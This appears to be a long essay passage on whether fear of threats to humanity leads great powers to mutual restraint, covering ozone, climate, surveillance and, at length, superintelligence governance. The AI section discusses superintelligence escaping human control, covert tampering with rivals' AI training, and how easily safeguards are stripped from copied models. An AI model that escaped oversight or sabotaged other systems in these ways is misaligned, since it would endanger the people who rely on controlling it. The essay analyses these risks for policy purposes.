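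By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Protocol's Ozone Secretariat. Every country has ratified the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists have finished the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

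Recovery over the Antarctic may take somewhat longer than the 2022 assessment suggested. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. One concern is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to ten years.

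The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes most of the difference to the polar vortex, a ring of cold winds that was unusually strong and persistent in 2026. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger.

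Some of the political effort is weakening. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, $335 million of it left over from earlier years. The fund had received a record $965 million for the previous three years, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Much of the money is for a newer task, reducing the use of CFC substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are to cut their use of these gases by about 80 per cent by 2047. At the same meeting, governments could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Nobody has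 fully explained why the air contains more HFC-23, one of these gases, than countries' reports imply.

#### Climate change beside ozone

Far more leaders have called climate change an existential threat than ever called ozone loss one, yet restraint has fallen well short. The UN summit in Antalya ended in November 2026 without a political decision, the first such failure since 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The United States had left the Paris Agreement in January and sent no delegation. Governments have made some progress. A draft text in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) puts expected warming at about 2.6 °C if countries carry out their plans in full, compared with more than 4 °C in some projections from before the Paris Agreement. But the carbon dioxide in the air is 53 per cent above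 its preindustrial level and still rising, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 reveals how climate risks outpace global action* (2026). The main difference from ozone is probably the price. A few companies made CFCs for a limited range of products, whereas whole economies run on fossil fuels, which for decades had no cheap replacement. That is changing for electricity, where renewable sources produced more than coal in 2025. If restraint now speeds up, it will be hard to tell whether greater fear among leaders or cheaper solar power is the cause.

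### What else could explain the restraint

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear winter | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as a danger to humanity? | Partly, in warnings of global epidemics | Yes, including possible extinction | As a danger to health everywhere, seldom as existential |
| Accepted by the great powers? | In public by both, but Soviet conduct contradicted it | By both leaders in speech, though the Pentagon used it to support existing policy | By the United States early, by China after it was offered funding |
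| What restraint followed? | A ban without inspections, which the Soviet Union broke | Elimination of one class of missile, until 2019 | A near-total phase-out |
| Did acceptance cause it? | Probably a minor cause | Possibly a contributing cause | An important cause, with low costs and trade pressure |

In all three cases, states could give up a weapon or chemical because they had a substitute for it. Nuclear weapons replaced biological weapons as a deterrent, and new chemicals replaced CFCs. Submarines and long-range missiles could reach many of the same targets as the missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated. Self-interest would therefore have led states to much of the same restraint as concern for humanity, so these cases are a weak test of Sears's theory.

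Great-power relations are another confounder. Washington and Moscow negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention as they were entering détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, and signed the INF Treaty as Gorbachev was ending the Cold War. Sears would say that these leaders could agree because they feared the common danger more than each other. But better relations may have come first. When a rival seems less threatening, a leader is freer to speak about humanity and to sign a treaty, and would perhaps have signed it without speaking that way.

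Every case also involved scientists with access to people in power, including Meselson, Sagan, Molina and Rowland. They clearly helped, because no politician would have noticed ozone loss or nuclear winter unaided. But access is not enough, since Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and achieved nothing. Scientists seem to succeed when they can offer governments a course of action that doesn't demand too much of them.

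Verification explains more about whether restraint lasted than about how it began. The Soviet Union built its huge secret biological weapons programme under a treaty that gave the other parties no way to check compliance. Monitoring exposed the illegal CFC-11, and the Russian cruise missile that the United States complained about in 2014 appeared after the INF inspections had ended. Fear of a common danger did not make up for the lack of inspections in either arms treaty.

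A stronger test would need a case in which great powers that were serious rivals plainly accepted that a danger was real and gave up a capability with no good substitute, along with documents showing why they held back. International control of atomic energy would have required serious rivals to give up such a capability, but they had not plainly accepted the danger. The danger of climate change is widely accepted, at least in words, and restraint requires large sacrifices, but governments have restrained themselves only in part.

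## Whether protecting humanity leads to restraint or coercion

Sears expected governments that put humanity first to limit their own dangerous weapons. But such governments could also decide that the danger is too great to leave other countries free to choose. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, took this view in the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb. He argued that, to save civilisation, the West should make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if necessary.

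### What people can do in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry object that the word "humanity" hides differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it. In 1946 an American naval officer asked the people of Bikini, a Pacific atoll, to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there, and told them it was for the good of mankind. In 1954 fallout from a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini poisoned people on neighbouring atolls, who had no part in the arms race. Hobson and Corry add that "humanity" once excluded peoples whom others called savages.

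This means mutual restraint can be unfair if every country faces the same limits. A treaty that froze every country's carbon emissions at today's level would burden Chad, where most people have no electricity, much more than the United States. Negotiators can address this by giving countries unequal duties, as they did when they paid poorer countries to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine a treaty's terms closely, but not to give up the goal.

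Confusing risks with threats is a harder mistake to correct. For Hobson and Corry, a threat is close and leads directly to harm, like a missile in flight. A risk is a condition that could allow harm later, like a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus. Emergency powers against a missile have an obvious end. But a government that uses the same powers against everything that might contribute to a catastrophe can justify controls on research, travel and publishing, and may never have a reason to lift them.

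Hobson and Corry also doubt that anyone can easily detach the language of security from the state. The modern form of that language dates from around 1940, when institutions of "national security" began to replace ministries of war, above all in the United States. It lets a sovereign decide when survival justifies breaking the ordinary rules. If the aim is to protect humanity, somebody has to make that decision for the whole planet, so existential security could bring in the idea of a world state without anyone arguing for it.

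As there is no world state, the strongest governments would probably decide how to protect humanity. Hobson and Corry note that liberal states have often justified wars as protecting human life, and they fear that a "global security elite" could present its own interests as humanity's. This is a serious problem for Sears, whose theory depends on agreement among great powers such as the United States, Russia and China, which together have less than a quarter of the world's people.

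### Surveillance to save civilisation

Concern for survival can also lead to mass surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

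The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

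If anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still succeed. The police would have to stop nearly 99.99 per cent to bring the expected number down to one.

Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene if it detects something suspicious. States might have only days or hours of warning after a dangerous discovery, so they might have to build the system before they knew they needed it. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and does not judge whether its benefits would outweigh such risks.

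But surveillance seems necessary here because anyone can cause the harm, not because of concern for humanity. A government that cared only about its own citizens would want the same tags, because a single bomber could destroy one of its cities. Bostrom proposes something different for dangers that only states can cause. He thinks that if nuclear technology let whichever side struck first escape almost unharmed, the most obvious solution would be for every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons under inspection. This is close to mutual restraint, although he expects a global authority to order it.

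Even against small groups, governments could use measures less extreme than the Panopticon. Bostrom suggests requiring background checks in some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. He expects such measures to give only partial protection, but this might be enough if the dangerous technique is difficult and few people can attempt it.

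### Disarming others by force

Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became strong enough to impose a "stabilization scheme" on everyone else. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what this might involve. The United States and Britain, both nuclear powers, went to war partly to remove the weapons of mass destruction they said Iraq had. In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), Paul Roe distinguishes their argument that Saddam Hussein would threaten other countries with such weapons from their argument that terrorists might obtain them. Nobody could trace the second risk to a particular group or date. Investigators later found no stockpiles of the kind the two governments had described.

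Even if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, invading it would not have been mutual restraint, because the invaders limited none of their own weapons in return. Other governments also learn from such a war that it is dangerous to be weak. North Korea has cited Iraq's fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

Forced disarmament may also remove little of the danger. In the invented game between two states, one weapons programme brings a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and two bring 6 per cent. A state that destroyed its rival's programme and kept its own would reduce the chance only to 5 per cent, not counting the risks of the war. If both states gave up their programmes, the chance would fall to zero. Force would remove more of the danger if the rival's programme caused most of it, for example because its laboratories were much less safe.

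The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lies between force and mutual restraint. Most of its members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each benefits when its neighbours keep that promise. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but all five still have them.

### When emergency measures are justified

Sears treated these dangers as a matter of security because they threaten survival, and because the word "security" gives them a priority that "environmental policy" or "public health" does not. He preferred mutual restraint and proposed neither conquest nor mass surveillance. That preference does not follow from treating the dangers as security threats, since a government could agree that humanity's survival comes first and still prefer force.

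Wæver usually wanted fewer security claims, but he accepted that making one is sometimes the responsible way to prevent the worst. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, describes how Europe's own past of war became the threat, which gave Europeans a reason to avoid conflict without making an enemy of any neighbour. A weapon could be the threat in the same way. Holm and Dreyer, in *Transformative securitization*, similarly argue that people can use the language of existential threat to rebuild a political order as well as to preserve one. This partly answers the worry that security always strengthens the existing state.

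Rita Floyd has developed tests for emergency measures that reasonable people would normally find unacceptable. Suppose someone publishes instructions for making a virus that could kill billions. A government wants to seize every privately owned DNA synthesis machine and search laboratories without warrants. The tests would apply as follows:

| Floyd's condition | Applied to the seizures and searches |
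|---|---|
| The threat is real and likely enough | Met if experts confirm that the instructions work, but not by a general fear of biotechnology |
| What needs protection has moral value | Met, because human beings are valuable in themselves |
| The government sincerely means to protect it | Not met if officials want to copy a rival company's research |
| The expected good outweighs the harm | Probably met, though delays to medical research would also cost lives |
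| Success is more likely than with less harmful options | Not met if monitored suppliers could stop dangerous orders just as well |
| The measures are limited to the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect basic rights | Police may take the machines but may not use the searches to look for tax fraud |
| The measures end when the threat has gone | Owners get their machines back once a vaccine protects the population |

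In Floyd's theory, a government that meets the conditions for starting emergency measures may take them but does not have to. This permission becomes a duty once ordinary politics has failed and emergency measures are the last resort. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd (2024) argues that states then have an overriding duty to protect the people inside their territory. She considers their duties to people elsewhere separately.

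The condition about success often favours mutual restraint. Seizing the machines in one country does nothing about a laboratory in another, so a government that wants its measures to work has to seek the same limits abroad. The condition about ending the measures is harder to apply. Nobody can withdraw instructions that have spread online, so if scientists never found a vaccine, the threat and the searches might both become permanent. Bostrom's surveillance system would fail the conditions from the start if states built it before anyone had identified a particular threat.

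Lewis-Jones uses Floyd's theory to suggest that a world government may be morally required, but also admits that a plan for global nuclear control has only marginal prospects while the great powers compete. If so, the plan seems to fail the theory's condition about success, and nobody can have a duty to attempt it yet.

Who applies the tests also matters. In a review of Floyd's book *The Duty to Secure*, Baciu (2024) asks from whose perspective a measure is supposed to be just. Floyd makes the UN Security Council responsible for responding to a danger when the people at risk have no one else to protect them. Baciu points out that the Council's members may disagree about what is just. Each permanent member can also veto action against itself. A great power can still reject the result when Floyd's tests show that its justification is bad.

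### Restraint without an emergency

Corry proposes "riskification" as an alternative to securitisation, which means governing the conditions that make harm possible instead of fighting an enemy. Roe illustrates the difference with burglary. The police can put burglars in prison, but householders can also fit alarms and fences, which make a break-in less likely whoever attempts it.

The United States and the Soviet Union managed risk in this way in 1972 when, after years of near misses at sea, they agreed that their warships would not aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships in simulated attacks. Each navy limited its conduct in return for the same from the other, and nobody had to declare that humanity was in danger. But both kept their fleets. Riskification is best at making a dangerous capability safer to keep, and gives governments less reason to abolish it. It also needs legal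 limits, since Bostrom's Panopticon is itself a way of managing risk.

Ordinary regulation can go further where states give up little by restraining themselves, as with the ozone layer. Governments could each require their DNA suppliers to screen orders, provided others did the same and customers could not avoid screening by buying abroad. Health and trade ministries could negotiate this without emergency powers. They would have much less success negotiating limits on a weapon that their generals considered vital.

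For such weapons, desecuritisation may be more useful. The form that Hansen calls "change through stabilisation" comes from Cold War détente. Each side accepts the other as legitimate and stops treating every dispute as a matter of survival, although the underlying conflict remains. Wæver partly wanted to help dissidents in eastern Europe change their societies without frightening their rulers into a crackdown. The superpowers signed several arms control agreements in this period, so détente seems able to produce mutual restraint. However, détente itself came partly from fear of catastrophe, since the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to want it.

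Détente also has a moral drawback, because it reassures repressive governments as well as peaceful ones. Other forms of desecuritisation may not encourage restraint. A government may replace one enemy with another, or an issue may disappear from public debate while the danger remains. If people stop talking about nuclear war, they won't press for smaller arsenals.

In *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, Kivimäki (2025) proposes "peacification", which means treating organised violence as a problem in a relationship. It involves finding out what each side does that frightens the other and looking for compromise, whereas a security approach involves identifying who is threatening us and trying to change their behaviour by force or pressure. Mutual restraint follows naturally from peacification. Kivimäki's example is arms control, which reduces both sides'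 power to destroy.

To test the idea, Kivimäki counted words in American presidential papers over 252 months from 1993 and compared the counts with changes in deaths in conflicts where the United States intervened. The more often presidents said "peace" relative to "security", the better the operations did, with a correlation of about 0.49. Kivimäki does not claim this proves causation. The evidence is weaker than 252 independent observations would be, because he gave every month of an operation the same success score. Presidents may also talk more about security when a war is going badly. Most of these wars were against much weaker opponents, so they provide little evidence about arms control between great powers.

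Kivimäki excludes pandemics and environmental dangers from peacification because nobody can make peace with a virus or the climate. But governments still have to agree on limits to dangerous research or carbon emissions, and better relations could make agreement easier. Peacification may therefore help with more dangers than Kivimäki allows, though only by removing an obstacle to agreement.

The game between two states shows why macrosecuritisation is not always necessary. A successful warning makes agreement possible by raising the perceived harm of a catastrophe. Détente or peacification could instead reduce the value of building from 3 to 1.5, because a lead matters less against a rival who seems less threatening. The boundary for conditional restraint would then fall from 60 to 30, and leaders who put the harm at only 40 could keep an agreement if they trusted each other, without changing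 their minds about the weapon.

Macrosecuritisation is therefore one of several routes to mutual restraint. It is most needed when rivals remain hostile and the weapon remains valuable, because the other routes then do little to produce restraint. But Sears expected governments in those conditions to fear the rival more than the weapon.

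## Artificial intelligence as a contested case

The third case in Sears's dissertation is artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that the United States and China both value highly and in which they are hostile rivals. The abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, dates the case from 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea that machines might escape human control to a wide audience. In other work, Sears had compared eight leading powers on nuclear war, climate change and AI to decide which states could destroy humanity. Shortly before his death, according to *Nathan Sears*, he was proposing a paper on AI and great-power politics that would cover a "Doomsday Machine" scenario.

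Sears concluded that the great powers had not agreed that AI threatens humanity. According to Futerman, Sears found that governments had mostly treated AI as a means to national supremacy. But Sears defended his dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Far more officials have since heard warnings that AI threatens humanity, so his conclusion may be out of date.

### The dispute of 2024

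"The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 online series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the United States should win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a country with superintelligence could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

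Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War. A lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology let the American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Superintelligence might open a similar gap within a year or two and let its owner find and disable a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers before they could retaliate.

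Aschenbrenner thought China could compete, because it builds power stations quickly and could steal American algorithms or finished models. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories and protect its lead, partly for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months to make sure it could control its systems, but with a two-month lead it would have to rush. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. *V. Parting Thoughts* in Situational Awareness condenses much of this into the tenet "America must lead".

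Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner's text was national securitisation in almost pure form. He counted seven uses of the word "existential", of which three described a race with China and only one clearly meant the danger of AI to humanity. This is better evidence than his counts of "national security" (31) and "humanity" (6), because it concerns what Aschenbrenner named as the threat. The other counts prove little, since anyone writing about military power will mention national security often.

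Futerman also argued that such writing helps to create the race it describes. If officials believe that national survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, they will hurry even if nobody is close behind. The United States did this when it continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed. Officials will also rule out a pause or a joint international project, and move decisions into secret committees. The American lead might then do little for safety, because officials who had heard for years that every month counts would be reluctant to spend six months on tests.

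Aschenbrenner might answer that he wants an American victory for everyone's benefit. He wrote that he believes in freedom because he does not know what the right values are, and he warned repeatedly of self-destruction. Futerman responds that the motive makes little difference if governments act on the instruction to win. Futerman's argument seems right about the effect on policy, but it does not show that winning is the wrong aim.

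### Whether an agreement would hold

Critics of Futerman objected that he treated the matter as a choice between narratives and neglected incentives. Aschenbrenner had already argued that any treaty would be unstable. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that they might never catch up if they fell a few months behind, so each would be tempted to race secretly to superintelligence. He compared this to reducing nuclear arsenals to very low numbers, where a small violation can be decisive.

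But AI may raise the chance of catastrophe as well as the size of the advantage. In the two-state game, where the first programme carried a 5 per cent risk, leaders would agree to hold back only if they thought the harm was more than 20 times as large as the advantage. If they thought the first superintelligence had a 25 per cent chance of escaping control, the harm would only have to be more than four times as large. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its system. Aschenbrenner thought a country with a comfortable lead could manage the problem, but a leader who doubted that would have much less reason to cheat.

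Futerman conceded that instability was the strongest argument against the kind of agreement he hoped for, but thought Aschenbrenner had underrated the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, a rival might attack before anyone finished building it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that without a prior treaty on other states' autonomy, the state that is behind will probably feel justified in attacking. Aschenbrenner himself expected strong incentives for a first strike. If neither side can race safely, both may prefer to stop. They would also start from a more equal position than in 1946, when only one side had the bomb.

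Futerman added that even if an agreement would be unstable, that would not by itself justify a race. Governments could regulate AI through ordinary politics, or treat it as a danger to humanity without signing a treaty. His logic is right, but an American president who believed China was racing would still want to know how ordinary regulation would keep the country safe.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also weakens his case against a treaty. He expected the largest AI projects to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. Other countries would probably notice a secret project of that size in time to respond, though they might not if stolen models and better algorithms let the country breaking the treaty finish within a few months. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while advanced AI requires enormous sites.

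### Sabotage, a promise or a halt

Later proposals rely on different modes of protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence through threats of sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* calls for a verified international ban.

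| | Threatened sabotage | One state's promise | Verified ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Any state's bid for dominance, whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it | A rival's fear of American dominance, which could lead it to start a war | Superintelligence itself, whoever builds it |
| Mode of protection | Deterrence | Unilateral restraint in use | Mutual restraint among members, with pressure on outsiders |
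| What states give up | The hope of a monopoly | The freedom to exploit a lead | The technology |

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance would start with espionage and then covertly tamper with the training of the rival's AI. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems of data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They think this standoff already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To keep it stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. That last agreement, modelled on the ABM Treaty, would be a form of mutual restraint that keeps the threat of attack credible.

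The main difficulty is knowing when to attack. AI improves through many small steps, and the same data centre can serve ordinary customers and train a dangerous model. A state might bomb a harmless business in a nuclear-armed country if it acts early, but waiting might leave it too late to stop a dangerous project. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Yet it rejects a moratorium partly because nobody could verify one. If states can monitor each other closely enough to know when to sabotage a project, they can probably also tell whether a treaty is working.

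Comparing AI with nuclear weapons does not settle whether vulnerable data centres are stabilising. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a proposal by Baum and colleagues for states to threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Such threats would protect the sites that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave vulnerable.

Patell and Guest address the fear that could lead a rival to attack. They recognise that a promise is easy to make, and that making a sacrifice in advance may not help either, because an aggressive government would gladly make it to avoid attack until it was strong enough to dominate. They therefore look for penalties that would apply only if the United States broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked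 a rival.

Such a promise works best when rivals are unsure what the United States can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one country dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first and an 80 per cent chance that it would then crush China. Together, these give a 20 per cent chance of China being crushed. A promise that halved the 80 per cent would lower this to 10 per cent, which might be low enough to prevent a war. If China were certain of American dominance, the same promise would lower the chance from 80 per cent only to 40 per cent.

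Patell and Guest discuss two reasons the promise weakens over time. A country that AI has made many times richer may find today's enormous penalty trivial, and a later president may want different things. Their proposal also leaves most of the danger to humanity in place. They are concerned with existential threats to particular countries, but an American AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous even if its owners had meant well.

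The ban proposed in Persuasion targets that danger directly. Members would prohibit superintelligence at home and verify that the others were doing the same. They could use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against countries that stayed outside. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain start with a ban of its own and then build a coalition. It argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that could extinguish humanity. This argument is humanity securitisation, though it also appeals to each state's interest in keeping its sovereignty.

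Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking. Verification is also hard. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need confidence both that the known AI systems lacked dangerous abilities and that no secret ones existed. Inspectors could look for secret systems by tracking large quantities of chips. Checking the known systems is harder, because the methods for testing what a system can do are still immature, and companies do not want to show competitors how they built their systems.

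### What governments are doing at the end of 2026

Britain now presents AI as a common danger. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He named the technology as the threat, rather than a rival. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. But Britain is not one of Sears's three great powers, and the compact is still a proposal.

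In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December. The newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would be real restraint, but unilateral unless China adopted something similar.

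China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft restricts exports but does not limit what Chinese companies may build for use at home. American chip export controls also restrict other countries' access while leaving American companies free to advance. Export controls can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but they are not mutual restraint, and each side can easily take the other's as an attempt to gain an advantage.

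One narrow understanding between Washington and Beijing does take the form of mutual restraint. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little, since neither wanted to hand over that decision, and the understanding provided no means of verification. The dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at Shenzhen two years later concerned nuclear risks.

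By Sears's three variables, the great powers have not accepted that AI threatens humanity and that this threat matters more than their rivalry. The distribution of power is unstable: the United States leads, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind, so each government can believe that a little more effort will win the contest.

Domestic influence is more mixed. AI companies have an interest in building AI, but many of their leaders have publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, which Futerman thinks will make it harder for them to dismiss the danger later. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that everyday commercial AI is hard to securitise because people's direct experience of it competes with abstract accounts of a threat. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may struggle to imagine the same technology ending civilisation.

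Leaders' beliefs are the hardest to judge. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an American politician who in 2025 called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". The politician also asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Unlike the fear that China will win, this concern gives Americans a reason to want Chinese engineers to be careful. But such statements do not reliably show how a government will act. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* found that governments that describe AI in similar terms govern it very differently.

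*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* doubts that governments should securitise AI at all. It finds that competing accounts of AI as a threat produce contradictory policies, and recommends managing the risks through conventional policymaking. The bills in Congress partly follow that approach. Conventional regulation may be enough for many harms, but it does not by itself give either great power assurance about what the other is building.

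### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that writers use the analogy especially to discuss how AI could upset the balance of power and intensify competition between the United States and China. The comparison is useful here, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that affect whether restraint could work.

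Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments owned nuclear weapons from the start. An AI treaty would therefore have to bind developers through each country's own laws, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC manufacturers. Rival states can still see privately developed AI as a threat. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers consistently linked the work of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, to American state power.

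Civilian uses of AI are also much harder to separate from dangerous ones than those of nuclear technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal report tried to separate dangerous nuclear plants from power stations, but the same AI chips can run a translation service or help design a weapon. Even a system that refused to help with weapons might make discoveries that others could use to build them. Very large training runs are perhaps the best available thing to limit, because most users of AI never need to carry one out.

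Verification is easier for advanced chips than for finished models. Chips resemble uranium, since few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. A model is more like a pathogen, because a thief who copies it once can reproduce it at will. Anyone who holds a copy can also strip out its safeguards cheaply, so inspectors who had confirmed that a model was safe would not know whether somebody had later altered it.

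Nobody can calculate the risks of superintelligence the way nuclear scientists could calculate some of the risks they were taking. Before the first atomic test, some of these scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk lower.

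A further difference is how long the danger lasts. Nuclear deterrence becomes more likely to fail the longer states rely on it, while many people think the danger from superintelligence will pass once engineers learn to control it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* questions this, since control may be a long and untidy process that can fail later. It borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

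If each step in AI development had a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, a company might well take the next one, but the chance of disaster over ten steps would be about 40 per cent. Each safe step would also make it harder to stop, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.
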